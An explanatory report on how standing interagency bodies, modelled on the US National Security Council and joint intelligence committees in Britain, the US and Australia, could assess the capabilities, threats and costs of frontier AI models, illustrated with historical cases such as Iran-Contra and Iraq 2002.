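# Interagency bodies for assessing the risks of frontier AI

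## What is a standing interagency advisory body, and why might frontier AI need one?

A standing interagency advisory body is a permanent committee made up of several government departments, under one chair, that recommends action to whoever holds the legal power to decide. Governments rely on such committees for matters that no single department can judge, such as a military intervention or the sale of a sensitive company to a foreign buyer. The best known is the US National Security Council. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Is the National Security Council?*, an act of Congress sets the council's core members, the president chairs it, and it mainly advises.

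The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models pose a similar problem. Before a government can respond to a new model, it needs to know what the model can do and who might misuse it, and to decide how much trade or goodwill abroad it is willing to lose by responding. The computer scientists, intelligence officers, diplomats and trade officials who know these things work in different departments and answer to different ministers.

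The general case for bringing agencies together is old. The Congressional Research Service's *Interagency Collaborative Arrangements and Activities*, a 2011 study for the US Congress, describes agencies that see their own work "through a single prism" and fight "turf battles" over money and jurisdiction. On this argument, regular joint work shows each agency what the others know. *Federal Interagency Coordinative Mechanisms* (2002), also from the Congressional Research Service, gives the objections. A committee adds a layer of bureaucracy and may outlive the problem it was set up to address. It may also be too weak to make departments cooperate, or strong enough to interfere with their proper work. These arguments are abstract, and only the record of particular bodies can show which of them hold.

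### The four features

A body's official name is a poor guide to what it is. GAO's *Managing for Results* (2012), a review by the US Government Accountability Office of how federal agencies work together, found groups of the same kind called "task force", "working group", "council" and "committee". Congress has even ordered the creation of permanent task forces to catch fugitives. Four features, each of which a body may have or lack, are a safer guide than its name.

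The first is permanence. A standing body continues from one question to the next, so its staff can compare this year's case with last year's and remember which sources misled them. The second is fixed membership, which means that a statute or an executive order assigns seats to particular offices. A president needs the legislature's consent to remove a seat assigned by statute, but can rewrite an executive order without it. If membership isn't fixed, whoever calls the meeting also chooses whose knowledge is considered.

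A body may also have a central chair who sets the agenda, runs the meeting and reports the result to the decision-maker. Without one, the Congressional Research Service warns, some members may take little or no part, which could endanger the whole effort. The choice of chair matters because the head of a member department brings that department's interests to the job.

The last feature is that the body is advisory. It makes recommendations, but someone else has the legal authority to make a binding decision, such as blocking a sale or refusing an export licence. In practice, the members may still determine the outcome if a senior official simply approves whatever they have agreed.

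These features separate the standing interagency body from four arrangements that resemble it.

A *lead agency* is a single department responsible for an initiative that also needs work from others. It may consult them widely, but it makes the decisions itself. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409, follows this pattern for one important decision. It creates the category of "covered frontier model" for models whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold set through a classified benchmarking process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, decides which models qualify. The director must first consult several named officials but does not need their agreement.

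A *temporary task force* can have the same members and chair as a standing body, but it disbands once it has reported, and its staff take their working knowledge back to their departments.

An *outside expert panel* draws on people who do not work for the government. US law treats these panels differently from interagency bodies. The U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023) chapter calls for panels with a fair balance of viewpoints, and for safeguards against improper influence by special interests or by the authority that appoints the members. It excludes any committee made up wholly of federal officers and employees, so an interagency body gets none of these protections from that law, and its founders must write their own. One example of an expert panel in AI is the group behind the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the scientific evidence. Twenty-nine nations,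 the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to the report's advisory panel, but the independent experts who contributed had full discretion over the content, according to the report (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Few government committees have that much discretion, but a panel of this kind cannot normally draw on secret intelligence.

A *regulator* has the power to impose requirements or prohibitions on companies, or to license them. Executive Order 14409 expressly states that its provisions on frontier models do not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new AI models, so the arrangements under it depend on developers' cooperation.

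### Frontier models and how people test them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write computer code, summarise a contract and explain a laboratory procedure, so its makers cannot list in advance everything it will be able to do. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it, and notes that the boundary shifts with the tools and permissions users give a model. Because the frontier moves, any one-off study of it will date quickly, which is one reason to have a standing body.

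To test a model for a particular danger, testers give it tasks related to that danger and score the results. To learn whether a model could help with hacking, for example, they might give it a program with a flaw they already know about and see whether it finds the flaw, whether it can write a working attack, and how its speed compares with a human expert's. They also use red teaming, in which people search for weaknesses and ways to misuse the system.

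A good score in such a test is easier to interpret than a bad one, because a model that writes a working attack has shown that it can, while a failure may be the fault of the test. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than its eventual users will have, and that small changes in the wording of a task can alter the result. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside testers also often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. They distinguish levels of access from "black-box", with minimal information about the model, to "white-box", which opens its inner workings to the tester, and argue that deeper access would mean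 fewer missed dangers.

Evaluation errors thus tend to understate risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) judges that most AI risk evaluations are biased toward underestimating the worst case, and its predecessor, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), held that current tests could not in general rule out a given harmful capability. Evaluations can also overstate risk, because a model that succeeds on a tidy test may not succeed in the messier conditions of a real attack.

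A capability assessment is a judgement, based on all this, of what a model can do and how much that raises a given danger, with a statement of how sure the assessor is. Ziosi and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for the tests themselves, and warn that test results "alone cannot express risk". The wider sense is more useful for government, because a minister can do very little with a table of scores and no statement of confidence.

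### Three questions under one word

When an official calls a model "dangerous", the word can carry three different claims.

The *capability question* is what the model can do. It is a technical question, which people can answer if they have access to the model, enough computing power and knowledge of the relevant field. Other competent people can check their answer.

The *threat question* is what harm adversaries or accidents could cause through that capability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) analyses risk along three lines: the environment in which people deploy the model, the source of the threat, and the capability that enables the harm. Only the last of these is a property of the model. A model that writes ransomware is more dangerous where hospitals run old software and criminal gangs are looking for tools. A government needs intelligence officers and the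 people who oversee hospitals to establish those facts.

The *cost question* is how much a response would harm trade, alliances and military advantage. Experts can estimate some of this harm, such as the sales a developer would lose under an export ban. But no experiment can show how much lost revenue or irritation among allies is worth accepting for a lower chance of an attack on the power grid. That is a political choice, and it should be made by people whom voters or a legislature can hold to account.

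Risk managers in other industries already separate estimating a risk from deciding whether to accept it. In the standards that Ziosi and colleagues review, risk *analysis* establishes how likely and how severe a harm is, and a separate stage, risk *evaluation*, compares the result with criteria agreed beforehand to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The *International AI Safety Report* has a similarly limited role. It supplies evidence for decision-makers but makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

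The separation is never complete. Someone has to choose which dangers to test for and how much evidence is enough to conclude that a model has crossed a threshold, and both choices depend on which mistake one would rather make. Still, allowing value judgements in those two choices is very different from letting how burdensome a response would be influence the whole estimate.

### A model that finds software flaws

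Suppose a developer tells the government that its next model, due for release in four weeks, has found several hundred unknown flaws in widely used software and can write working attacks for some of them. This case is close to reality, since the 2026 Singapore document already describes models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos as increasingly able to carry out cyberattacks on their own. Four ministries would have something to contribute.

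The defence ministry knows how hostile states break into networks and which of its own systems contain the flaws. It wants early access to the model to repair those systems. It may also want some of the flaws to stay secret so that it can use them against others.

Finance ministry officials know which banks and payment systems run the affected software and how long a bank takes to install a patch. They want the release delayed until the patches are in place, and no public alarm in the meantime.

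The foreign ministry can say which allies depend on the same software and how they would react if they first learned of the danger from the press. It can also judge whether a rival government would see restricting the model as a hostile act. It wants time to warn friendly governments and perhaps offer them access.

Officials at the commerce ministry want the sale to go ahead. They know the developer, its competitors and its foreign customers, and can estimate how soon a company abroad will sell something equivalent. Once that happens, delaying the sale at home does little for safety.

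The actual US departments fit this sketch fairly well, with some complications. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 survey by an organisation that places technical specialists in government, says the NSA has one of the government's deepest pools of cyber talent and describes the Treasury as the department historically responsible for securing banking and finance. The Commerce Department contains both an office that tests AI models and the bureau that runs export controls, so its work bears on both the capability question and the cost question. Executive Order 14409 does not mention the State Department, which would know most about the allies.

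Government committees call each of these wants an *equity*, meaning an interest that a department has a duty to defend in an interagency decision. Having one is legitimate, and a finance ministry, for example, should worry about the banks. Problems start when equities influence the estimate. Suppose the testers report working attacks for 30 flaws out of a sample of 100. An official who wants control over the model will emphasize the 30, while one who wants it on the market will emphasize the other 70. A third, whose department already wanted a delay, will ask for another month of tests. Even though nobody has lied, the paper that reaches the head of government may depend more on who argued longest than on what the testers found.

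### Two tests for any such body

A good body therefore has to get the estimate right and keep its members' interests from biasing it.

The body's estimates are right if its judgements of capability and threat hold up against later events and its stated confidence matches how often it is correct. The body must also include the right people, which is why GAO asks whether a joint arrangement includes all relevant participants. Finally, it must deliver its estimates in time. Under Executive Order 14409, the government may see a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners, so a committee that needs three months to agree on a text would miss that window.

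Procedure can help keep interests out of the estimate. The body can settle the capability question before anyone raises the downsides of a response. It can record dissent so that minority views reach the decision-maker intact, and it can choose a chair who has no department to protect. Without such procedures, a department that controls the tests, the membership or the wording of the summary could shape the estimate to suit its interests. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on a similar problem in early AI audits that passed as "external" although the developer had chosen and paid the assessor, defined the scope and might have been able to veto publication of a bad result.

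The two aims conflict because each added department brings both knowledge and a stake in the outcome, and the departments that know most about a danger usually have the most to gain or lose from the response. Fixed membership makes this harder, since different dangers require different knowledge. Treasury had very limited involvement in AI policy until models became good at hacking, and Horizon expects that a comparable leap in biology would give a larger role to the offices that deal with biological incidents. Members chosen for a cyber crisis might be the wrong people to judge a pathogen, but a president who can change the membership for each new danger can also leave out the department most likely to object.

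## How does the US National Security Council combine political, military and economic advice?

The National Security Council (NSC) brings the president together with the heads of the main diplomatic, military and economic departments. Several layers of lower committees prepare the questions they discuss. Congress created the NSC in 1947, after presidents had tried narrower arrangements for three decades.

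### Before 1947

For most of US history the president coordinated foreign and military policy himself, with help from his cabinet. World War I made that impractical, and in 1916 Congress set up the Council of National Defense, made up of the secretaries of War, Navy, Interior, Agriculture, Commerce and Labor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council* (2022), the council's job was economic mobilization, so it had no seat for the Secretary of State, who was responsible for relations with the allies and the enemy. The government disbanded it in 1921.

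The next attempt came in 1938, when reports of Axis activity in Latin America worried the State Department. Secretary of State Cordell Hull proposed a committee of senior officers from State, War and Navy, which met irregularly and mostly exchanged information. During World War II, President Roosevelt relied on the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services), a few trusted advisers and his personal contact with Winston Churchill. Departments also formed joint committees. These helped, but there were so many that they got in each other's way, and many advised the president's advisers instead of the president.

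The NSC's most successful predecessor was the State-War-Navy Coordinating Committee, formally in place by 1945. Assistant secretaries from the three departments sat on it, and it had its own secretariat and subcommittees for particular regions and topics. Diplomats and military planners could therefore work out a common position before their superiors met. But the committee did not take up fundamental questions of national policy in the early months of the Cold War, and its members worked for the secretaries of their own departments. No permanent body yet gave the president diplomatic, military and economic advice together.

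### The 1947 act and its seats

The National Security Act of 1947 mainly reorganized the armed forces. Congress mostly debated whether to put them under a single department, and few members objected to the council. But members did want assurances that the council would be a civilian body and that the new defence secretary would not dominate it.

Under the act, the council advises the president on "the integration of domestic, foreign, and military policies relating to the national security". It must also weigh the country's aims, commitments and risks against its military power, and make recommendations. The same people therefore judge the risk and recommend the response, two tasks that risk managers in other industries try to separate.

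The council's original members were the president, the secretaries of State, Defense, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force, and the chairman of the National Security Resources Board, which dealt with industrial and civilian mobilization. Four of the seven ran military departments. Congress corrected this imbalance in 1949 by removing the three service secretaries and adding the vice president.

The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title names seven members of the National Security Council: the president, the vice president, the secretaries of State, Defense, Energy and the Treasury, and the director of the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. Congress added Energy in 2007, the Treasury in 2017 and the pandemic office in 2022. The president may appoint other officials as members without asking Congress. In January 2025, President Trump added the attorney general, the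 interior secretary, the White House chief of staff and his chief national security aide, the National Security Advisor, for a total of eleven. He did so in the White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025), the memorandum that sets out the council's procedure.

A president could give an AI official a seat in the same way. A statutory seat would be more secure but might come late. The pandemic office got its seat almost three years after COVID-19 reached the United States.

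### How economic advice arrived

In 1947, the council's only economic seat belonged to the chairman of the National Security Resources Board, who dealt with whether American industry could supply a war, a much narrower subject than trade or finance. President Eisenhower abolished the board in 1953, and the council's statutory membership eventually shrank to the president, the vice president and the secretaries of State and Defense. Under George H. W. Bush, the treasury secretary attended meetings only when the subject required it.

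President Clinton gave economic advice a larger role. In 1993 he created the National Economic Council, a separate White House body for economic policy, led by an Assistant to the President for Economic Policy. He also made that assistant and the treasury secretary members of the NSC. The treasury secretary's membership depended on each president's directive until Congress made it law in 2017.

The 2025 memorandum does not include the head of the National Economic Council among the NSC's members or regular invitees. The National Security Advisor may invite any senior official, and may let one from another White House policy council chair or co-chair a cabinet-level meeting. The Commerce Department, which tests AI models and controls exports, has no regular seat either. Whether anyone raises the commercial cost of a decision with the full council can therefore depend on whom the National Security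 Advisor invites.

Congress can be more specific. It established a committee on weapons proliferation inside the NSC, and the U.S. Code's *National Security Council Committee on Nonproliferation* section includes Commerce and the Treasury as members alongside State, Defense, Energy and the head of the CIA. Lawmakers could write a similar list for AI, but that would not ensure that the committee meets.

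### Advisers without a vote

The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, advise the council but are not members. Separate laws make the Chairman its principal military adviser and the Director its principal intelligence adviser. According to the Congressional Research Service, this status is meant to help keep politics out of their advice. The 2025 memorandum calls them and the director of the CIA "non-voting" advisers.

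An intelligence director who voted for an arms embargo would have a personal stake in later reports on whether it was working. Colleagues who had voted against it would have a reason to distrust those reports. A director who has no vote can say that the embargo is failing without admitting a mistake. Under the same rule for AI, the official who reports what a model can do would have no vote on whether to restrict it.

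The protection is limited. The president can still dismiss an adviser who brings unwelcome news. Some voting members also control sources of information. The Secretary of Defense, for example, is in charge of the National Security Agency. The U.S. Code also does not guarantee the two advisers a place at meetings, because it provides only that the president "may" designate them to attend. Under the memorandum they attend regularly, but the National Security Advisor has the final say over who comes to each meeting.

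### One question on its way to the president

The memorandum sets up three levels of committee below the council. Take again the hypothetical developer whose new model finds software flaws, and suppose the government has to decide whether to ask for a delay. (The AI directives of 2026 give the NSC only a small part in such matters.)

The question would normally start in a Policy Coordination Committee, made up mostly of assistant-secretary-level officials. A member of the NSC staff chairs it, invites the departments and can set up a smaller working group. The departments bring facts and proposals, which here might include test results, a list of banks that run the affected software and an estimate of lost sales. The staff must gather the relevant intelligence, work out the risks and costs of each option, and present the options fairly. The staff can also add options no department has proposed.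 The committee produces an options paper, which might compare releasing the model on schedule, asking for a month's delay, and giving early access to the companies that need to repair their software.

The paper then goes to the Deputies Committee, chaired by the Principal Deputy National Security Advisor. The second-ranking officials of State, the Treasury, Defense, Justice and Energy normally attend, with deputies from the intelligence agencies and the Joint Chiefs as non-voting advisers. The committee checks that the analysis is complete and the question is ready for a decision, and can decide it where appropriate. An official from Commerce attends only if the chair asks for one.

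If the question is important enough, it goes to the Principals Committee, where cabinet members meet under the National Security Advisor. They take separate polls on whether the matter needs the president's attention and on what to do. The committee can settle a matter only if every voting member present supports the same option or formally abstains. A single formal objection sends it to the president. If everyone except the treasury secretary wanted the model released on schedule, the treasury secretary could force the issue upward, but the Director of National Intelligence, who has no vote, could not do so even if convinced that the others had misread the test results.

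The rule protects a minority, but it also pressures members to find wording that nobody will object to. That wording may hide a disagreement the president would want to know about.

After each meeting, the executive secretary, who heads the NSC staff, circulates the committee's conclusions, the issues it left undecided, and each department's tasks. A voting member who thinks the record is wrong has three business days to say so in writing, and can appeal to the White House chief of staff. Members can use this procedure only to correct the record, not to reopen the committee's judgement.

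The president chairs the council, the highest level of the system. Its members receive the principals' recommendations and the results of their discussion, and the staff must report disagreements "with accuracy and fidelity". The president then decides, and may overrule everyone present. The National Security Advisor records the decision and sends it to the departments, which carry it out while the deputies monitor progress.

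The chair has a great deal of power at every level. Voting members may propose agenda items, but the chair decides whether to accept them, and a department that has not been invited to a meeting cannot use its right to object.

### What the statute does not secure

The statute names the National Security Council's members and functions, but it does not require the president to call a meeting before acting or to follow the council's advice. The lower committees exist only by presidential directive.

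In the Iran-Contra affair, the United States took part in secret sales of weapons to Iran from August 1985, hoping to free American hostages in Lebanon and open relations with moderates in Tehran. NSC staff ran much of the operation, and some of the proceeds apparently went to the Contras, Nicaraguan rebels whom Congress had restricted the government from supporting. President Reagan appointed a three-member board to find out what had gone wrong. The Tower Commission (1987), as it became known, interviewed more than 80 witnesses and also studied how the NSC had performed in twelve earlier crises.

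The board concluded that the NSC process "did not fail, it simply was largely ignored". Cabinet members often had no notice of the agenda when they met, and nobody seems to have kept formal minutes. Officials below cabinet level never gave the plan a rigorous review. The operation relied at first on an intermediary named Ghorbanifar, whom the CIA had stopped trying to recruit in 1980 because it considered him neither reliable nor trustworthy. A rigorous review by those officials would probably have brought that judgement to the cabinet's attention, but according to the board, the intelligence questions do not appear to have been raised.

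The secretaries of State and Defense, George Shultz and Caspar Weinberger, did both tell the president they opposed the sales. When he went ahead, they distanced themselves from the programme, and neither insisted on a formal review. The board thought the outcome "could well have been different" if the president had made full use of the system. That is plausible, but he was deeply committed to freeing the hostages and might have approved the sales even after reading a well-prepared options paper. The board also had a short deadline, and two central figures, National Security Advisor John Poindexter and his aide Oliver North, refused to appear before it.

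Despite its findings, the Tower board did not want Congress to tighten the rules. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tower group's recommendations* (1987) reports that the board recommended against substantive changes to the NSC's structure and against requiring Senate confirmation for the National Security Advisor. Board member Brent Scowcroft said the problem was "one of people, not of process", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NSC Staff Is Faulted for Making Policy in Secret*. The board reasoned that a president who dislikes a compulsory system will work around it through informal groups, making the official council irrelevant.

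This is a serious objection to fixing procedures in law, but it applies to some rules more than others. Officials can easily satisfy a duty to meet by holding a meeting without any real discussion, but a duty to keep minutes, or to show the president a written dissent, is harder to evade and leaves the president just as free to decide.

### How large a staff?

The NSC's committees depend on its staff, who chair the working-level meetings and write the papers. The staff averaged about 50 people in the early 1990s, and the Congressional Research Service later put the number at 300 to 400. In 2016 Congress limited the professional staff to 200, excluding support and administrative staff.

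In May 2025 the Trump administration began a much sharper reduction. Axios' *Trump, Rubio take aim at National Security Council's "Deep State"* (2025) reported a plan to cut the 350-person staff by about half and transfer many of the council's powers to the State and Defense departments. Slattery and Holland's *White House National Security Council slashes staff in dramatic restructuring, sources say* (2025) cited sources who said the aim was a staff of just a few dozen.

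There is a good case for a small staff. Critics argue that a large one drifts into running operations and lets fairly junior people at the White House micromanage whole departments. Robert O'Brien, a National Security Advisor in Trump's first term, complained that the staff was too big and that too many holdovers from earlier administrations were trying to direct policy. He proposed a policy staff of 60, the number he said Eisenhower employed, according to NPR's *Trump shrinks National Security Council in major foreign policy shakeup*. There is also a democratic argument. An unnamed White House official quoted in KIOS's *All eyes are on Rubio as he navigates the world* (2026) called the administration's approach "a top-down, not a bottom-up process", because voters elected the president to carry out his own foreign policy.

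A small NSC staff would not have prevented Iran-Contra, which people often think of when they worry about the staff running operations. Oliver North, the NSC staff member who ran much of it, needed only a handful of colleagues and a network of private businessmen.

The argument against deep cuts is that fewer questions may get a proper review before they reach the cabinet, because a member of the NSC staff chairs each Policy Coordination Committee. Having State or Defense lead the reviews instead would put a department with its own interests in charge. John Bolton, another of Trump's former National Security Advisors, told KIOS that following the process improves the odds of a successful policy but does not guarantee it. Emily Horne, an NSC spokesperson under President Biden, questioned how much analysis the government had done of the wider consequences before US forces captured Venezuela's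 president, Nicolás Maduro. The White House official replied that Venezuela was stable and that the results were a sufficient answer to the criticism.

Neither side has much evidence. Bolton has been a fierce critic of Trump since he lost his job, and the result in Venezuela, good or bad, would not prove whether the preparation was sound. The administration's later hiring is a better clue. *Trump Administration Restaffs National Security Council After Cutting Its Size* (Sullivan, Lai and Drozdiak, 2025) reported that the administration began hiring NSC staff again later in 2025. This suggests that the White House had found the cuts too deep, at least for the number of crises it was facing.

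### One person in two offices

Secretary of State Marco Rubio has also served as National Security Advisor since May 2025. The appointment was temporary at first, but Trump had made it permanent by September 2026, according to Townhall's *Sec. of State Marco Rubio Is Officially Trump's National Security Advisor* (2026), which relies on officials who spoke to Fox News Digital. The only other person to hold both offices at once was Henry Kissinger, from 1973 to 1975.

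When the Secretary of State is also the national security adviser, foreign governments know that he speaks for the White House. The White House official quoted by KIOS said that holding both jobs made Rubio more effective at carrying out the president's directives. But Bolton doubted that anyone, "including Henry Kissinger", had the time to really do both.

Rubio's two jobs also have conflicting duties, a more basic difficulty that would remain even if he had unlimited time. Under the 2025 memorandum, the Secretary of State is a member with a department to defend, while the National Security Advisor sets the agenda, decides who attends, chairs the principals and must report everyone's views to the president fairly. Rubio now holds both seats, out of the council's eleven. If State and the Treasury disagree about sanctions, he represents one side and also runs the meeting. The memorandum allows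 him to let another official chair it, but only he can make that choice.

Under Reagan's first arrangement, the secretaries of State and Defense and the head of the CIA each chaired a senior committee in their own field, and most of those committees fell into disuse. The Tower Commission recommended that the National Security Advisor chair them instead. It also thought the Advisor should ideally keep a low public profile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tower Report More Involved With NSC Than Iran-Contra*. If the Advisor is also Secretary of State, that person can hardly keep a low profile, and moving the chair from a department head to the Advisor changes very little.

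## How do agencies turn differing views into one assessment?

A joint assessment is one written judgement that several agencies have agreed on, sometimes with a note of who disagreed. Intelligence services have produced joint assessments of foreign armies and weapons programmes for decades, and Britain, the United States and Australia each have a fixed procedure for producing them.

### Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee

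The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), established in 1936, gives British ministers and senior officials agreed assessments on defence, security and foreign affairs. According to the UK government's *Joint Intelligence Organisation* page, a separate staff of that name drafts most of them, using secret intelligence, published material and the knowledge of outside experts. The staff's subjects include emerging technology.

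Powerbase's *Joint Intelligence Committee*, a wiki page that quotes an older official description, outlines how the committee's assessments are produced. Drafters seconded from various departments and services take each draft to a Current Intelligence Group, where specialists from across government examine it. A specialist who thinks the draft relies too heavily on one source can object there, before any agency head has taken a position. The committee then reviews and endorses the draft.

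The heads of the three intelligence agencies sit on the committee with senior officials from departments such as the Foreign Office, the Ministry of Defence, the Home Office and the Treasury. Policy departments therefore help to agree the facts. A Treasury official who helped to agree an assessment would find it hard to dismiss it later as the agencies' opinion, and may also know things the agencies don't. The risk is that officials whose ministers already favour a policy also negotiate over the evidence for it.

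The chair answers to the prime minister for the committee's work. An earlier government page, *Joint Intelligence Committee*, also makes the chair responsible for ensuring that the committee warns of threats, and tells members to alert their ministers to any assessment that seems to require action. The chair also heads the drafting staff, and so supervises both the people who write the assessments and the committee meant to criticise them. Markson (2026), in *New chair of Joint Intelligence Committee named*, reported that Adrian Bird would take over both jobs on 3 July 2026. He had been chief of Defence Intelligence, one of the services whose views the committee has to weigh.

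### The US National Intelligence Estimate

The National Intelligence Council produces the US counterpart to a JIC assessment, the National Intelligence Estimate. Best's *The National Intelligence Council* (2011) described the council as some 18 senior analysts and policy experts appointed by the Director of National Intelligence.

An estimate begins with terms of reference, which define the main questions, assign the drafting and set a deadline. As the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates* explains, analysts from several agencies then write a draft, which the National Intelligence Council criticises before sending it to the other agencies. Agency representatives meet to review the draft line by line. After consulting their own agencies, they give each key judgement a level of confidence. They also ask the people who collected the intelligence whether the sources are sound. The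 heads of the agencies then approve the estimate at the National Intelligence Board.

Only intelligence agencies take part, so policy officials have no formal say over the text. According to a declassified CIA account, the agency heads help to protect the process against "undue policy pressures". However, several of these agencies are part of policy departments, including the intelligence offices of the State Department, the Treasury and the Energy Department.

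The agencies do not have to agree. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law requires an estimate to include alternative views "whenever the Council considers appropriate", and these may appear in the text or in footnotes. The conclusions still count as the official position of the intelligence director, whom President Trump chose in October 2026 to also head the federal AI task force. Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director, wrote in 1987 that his superior, William Casey, had more than once approved an estimate despite personally disagreeing with it. This left the analysts' judgement intact, but the law does not require later directors to do the same.

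Separate confidence levels let one document make claims of different strength. In 2007 the agencies judged "with high confidence" that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. They also judged, with "moderate-to-high confidence", that Iran was at least keeping open the option of building such weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2008). A reader who remembers only the halt will be much more reassured than the agencies intended.

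### Australia's assessments board

Australia has set out in law both who sits on its assessments board and how dissent is treated. Justice Robert Hope's royal commission recommended an independent agency to assess political, strategic and economic questions for the prime minister, according to the explanatory memorandum to the 2018 intelligence bill. Parliament created the agency, and a National Assessments Board to consider its work, in the *Office of National Assessments Act 1977*.

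The 1977 act required the board to include an official from Foreign Affairs, one from Defence, a member of the armed forces and a public servant with expertise in economics from another department. The agency's director-general chaired it. A second board considered assessments that were mainly economic.

The *Office of National Intelligence Act 2018* renamed the agency and kept only the National Assessments Board. As passed, it gives seats to the prime minister's department, Foreign Affairs and Trade, Defence, Home Affairs, the Treasury and the Defence Force. The prime minister may appoint further members, and the director-general, who still chairs the board, may add people for a single assessment. This partly solves the problem of fixed membership, because the director-general can add a biologist for an assessment of pathogens but cannot leave out the Treasury.

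The director-general must consult the board on every national assessment, before issuing it if practicable. If the director-general and the board disagree significantly, they must try to settle the matter, and if they fail, the director-general must give every recipient a statement of what they disagree about. Australian readers therefore have a legal right to know about such a disagreement, whereas US readers learn of a dissent only when the council thinks it appropriate. The Australian right covers disagreements between the director-general and the board, but it doesn't mention a lone member whom the rest of the board has overruled.

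The act also bars the prime minister from directing the content or conclusions of an assessment. The director-general serves a term of up to five years, which the government can end early only on listed grounds such as misbehaviour or incapacity. The prime minister must consult the leader of the opposition before recommending anyone for the post. Even so, the appointment of Kathy Klugman, a diplomat who had advised Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, caused some controversy. The Strategist's *Ten issues facing the new director-general of national intelligence* defended her, noting that her predecessor had been similarly close to the government that appointed him. That is a fair defence of Klugman, but it also suggests a pattern of appointing people close to the government, and a prime minister who can't dictate conclusions can still choose a director-general who is likely to share his own.

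### Iraq, 2002

The British and American procedures both produced wrong assessments of Iraq's weapons. In an October 2002 estimate completed in less than a month, US agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After US-led forces invaded in March 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear weapons programme.

Some agencies had dissented. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme. The Energy Department's intelligence office, which could consult the government's centrifuge specialists, thought that the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were probably not for enriching uranium, although it accepted that a nuclear programme was under way. Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq was developing small unmanned aircraft mainly to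 spread biological agents. All three objections turned out to be right. On the tubes and the aircraft, the dissenters had the most relevant technical knowledge, so weighing the agencies' expertise instead of counting agencies might have given the right answer. The version published that month did not say which agencies had dissented.

No agency dissented from the judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Much of the evidence for its supposed mobile biological laboratories came from one informant for German intelligence, code-named Curveball, who later admitted he had lied. Several agencies could agree about the laboratories with no evidence beyond his reports.

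In Britain the JIC reached similar conclusions, and its chair, John Scarlett, took charge of drafting a dossier that the government published in September 2002. Specialists in the Defence Intelligence Staff, including Brian Jones, objected in writing that parts of it were too certain. Their superiors overruled them, relying on a new secret report that the specialists were not allowed to see. The objections went no further than the Defence Intelligence Staff. MI6 withdrew the secret report in 2003.

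Lord Butler's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) found no evidence of deliberate distortion, but considered it a serious weakness that the dossier did not make clear the JIC's warnings about how limited the intelligence was. The government had wanted a document to argue its case in public, and Butler concluded that producing one had strained the committee's neutrality. He recommended that the chair be someone who had dealt with ministers in a very senior role and was "demonstrably beyond influence", and therefore probably in his last post. An official who hopes for another job has a reason to please the people who will award it. Scarlett, the JIC's chair, was about to become head of MI6, an appointment that Butler supported.

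Sir John Chilcot's *The Report of the Iraq Inquiry* (2016) found that ministers had presented the threat from Iraq's weapons of mass destruction with "a certainty that was not justified". It found no evidence that the prime minister's office had improperly influenced the text of the government's 2002 dossier. But in Chilcot's view, the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) should have made clear to Tony Blair that the intelligence did not establish "beyond doubt" what he said it did. Neither the JIC nor the policy departments had examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had such weapons.

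A chair with no further career ambitions might have insisted on including the missing warnings. But the chair's independence may not have corrected the underlying judgement, because the committee's members seem to have believed it themselves. Correcting it would have required someone to argue the opposite case and someone with the right expertise to see the report used to overrule Jones.

### The Net Evaluation Subcommittee

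National Intelligence Estimates describe foreign developments. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* points out that they are not net assessments, which compare US and foreign capabilities directly. But the harm a new weapon can do depends on the victim's defences as well as the attacker's strength. In 1955 the Eisenhower administration set up a permanent body, the National Security Council's Net Evaluation Subcommittee, to judge the two together.

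The subcommittee had to estimate how much damage the Soviet Union could inflict on the continental United States in a general war, taking account of planned US defences. The National Security Council's *NSC Report* (1958), Eisenhower's revised directive for the subcommittee, made the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff its chair. The other members were the director of the CIA, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, the head of civil defence and the chairmen of two committees on internal security. Neither the State Department nor the Treasury had a seat.

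The subcommittee reported by 15 November each year on the situation about three years ahead, and had to report sooner if it saw a significant change. It could call on any agency for information. Members acted as individuals, and the directive did not expect them to answer for technical conclusions outside their own agency's field. Reports were to show dissents in footnotes where possible. The president chose the staff director, who could send the president separate comments through the chairman.

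In one set of studies, the staff war-gamed a nuclear war on 1 July of each year from 1964 to 1968, with the United States striking first in one version and the Soviet Union in the other. According to the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, they held certain key parameters constant so that a change in the result would more likely reflect a change in the two sides' forces.

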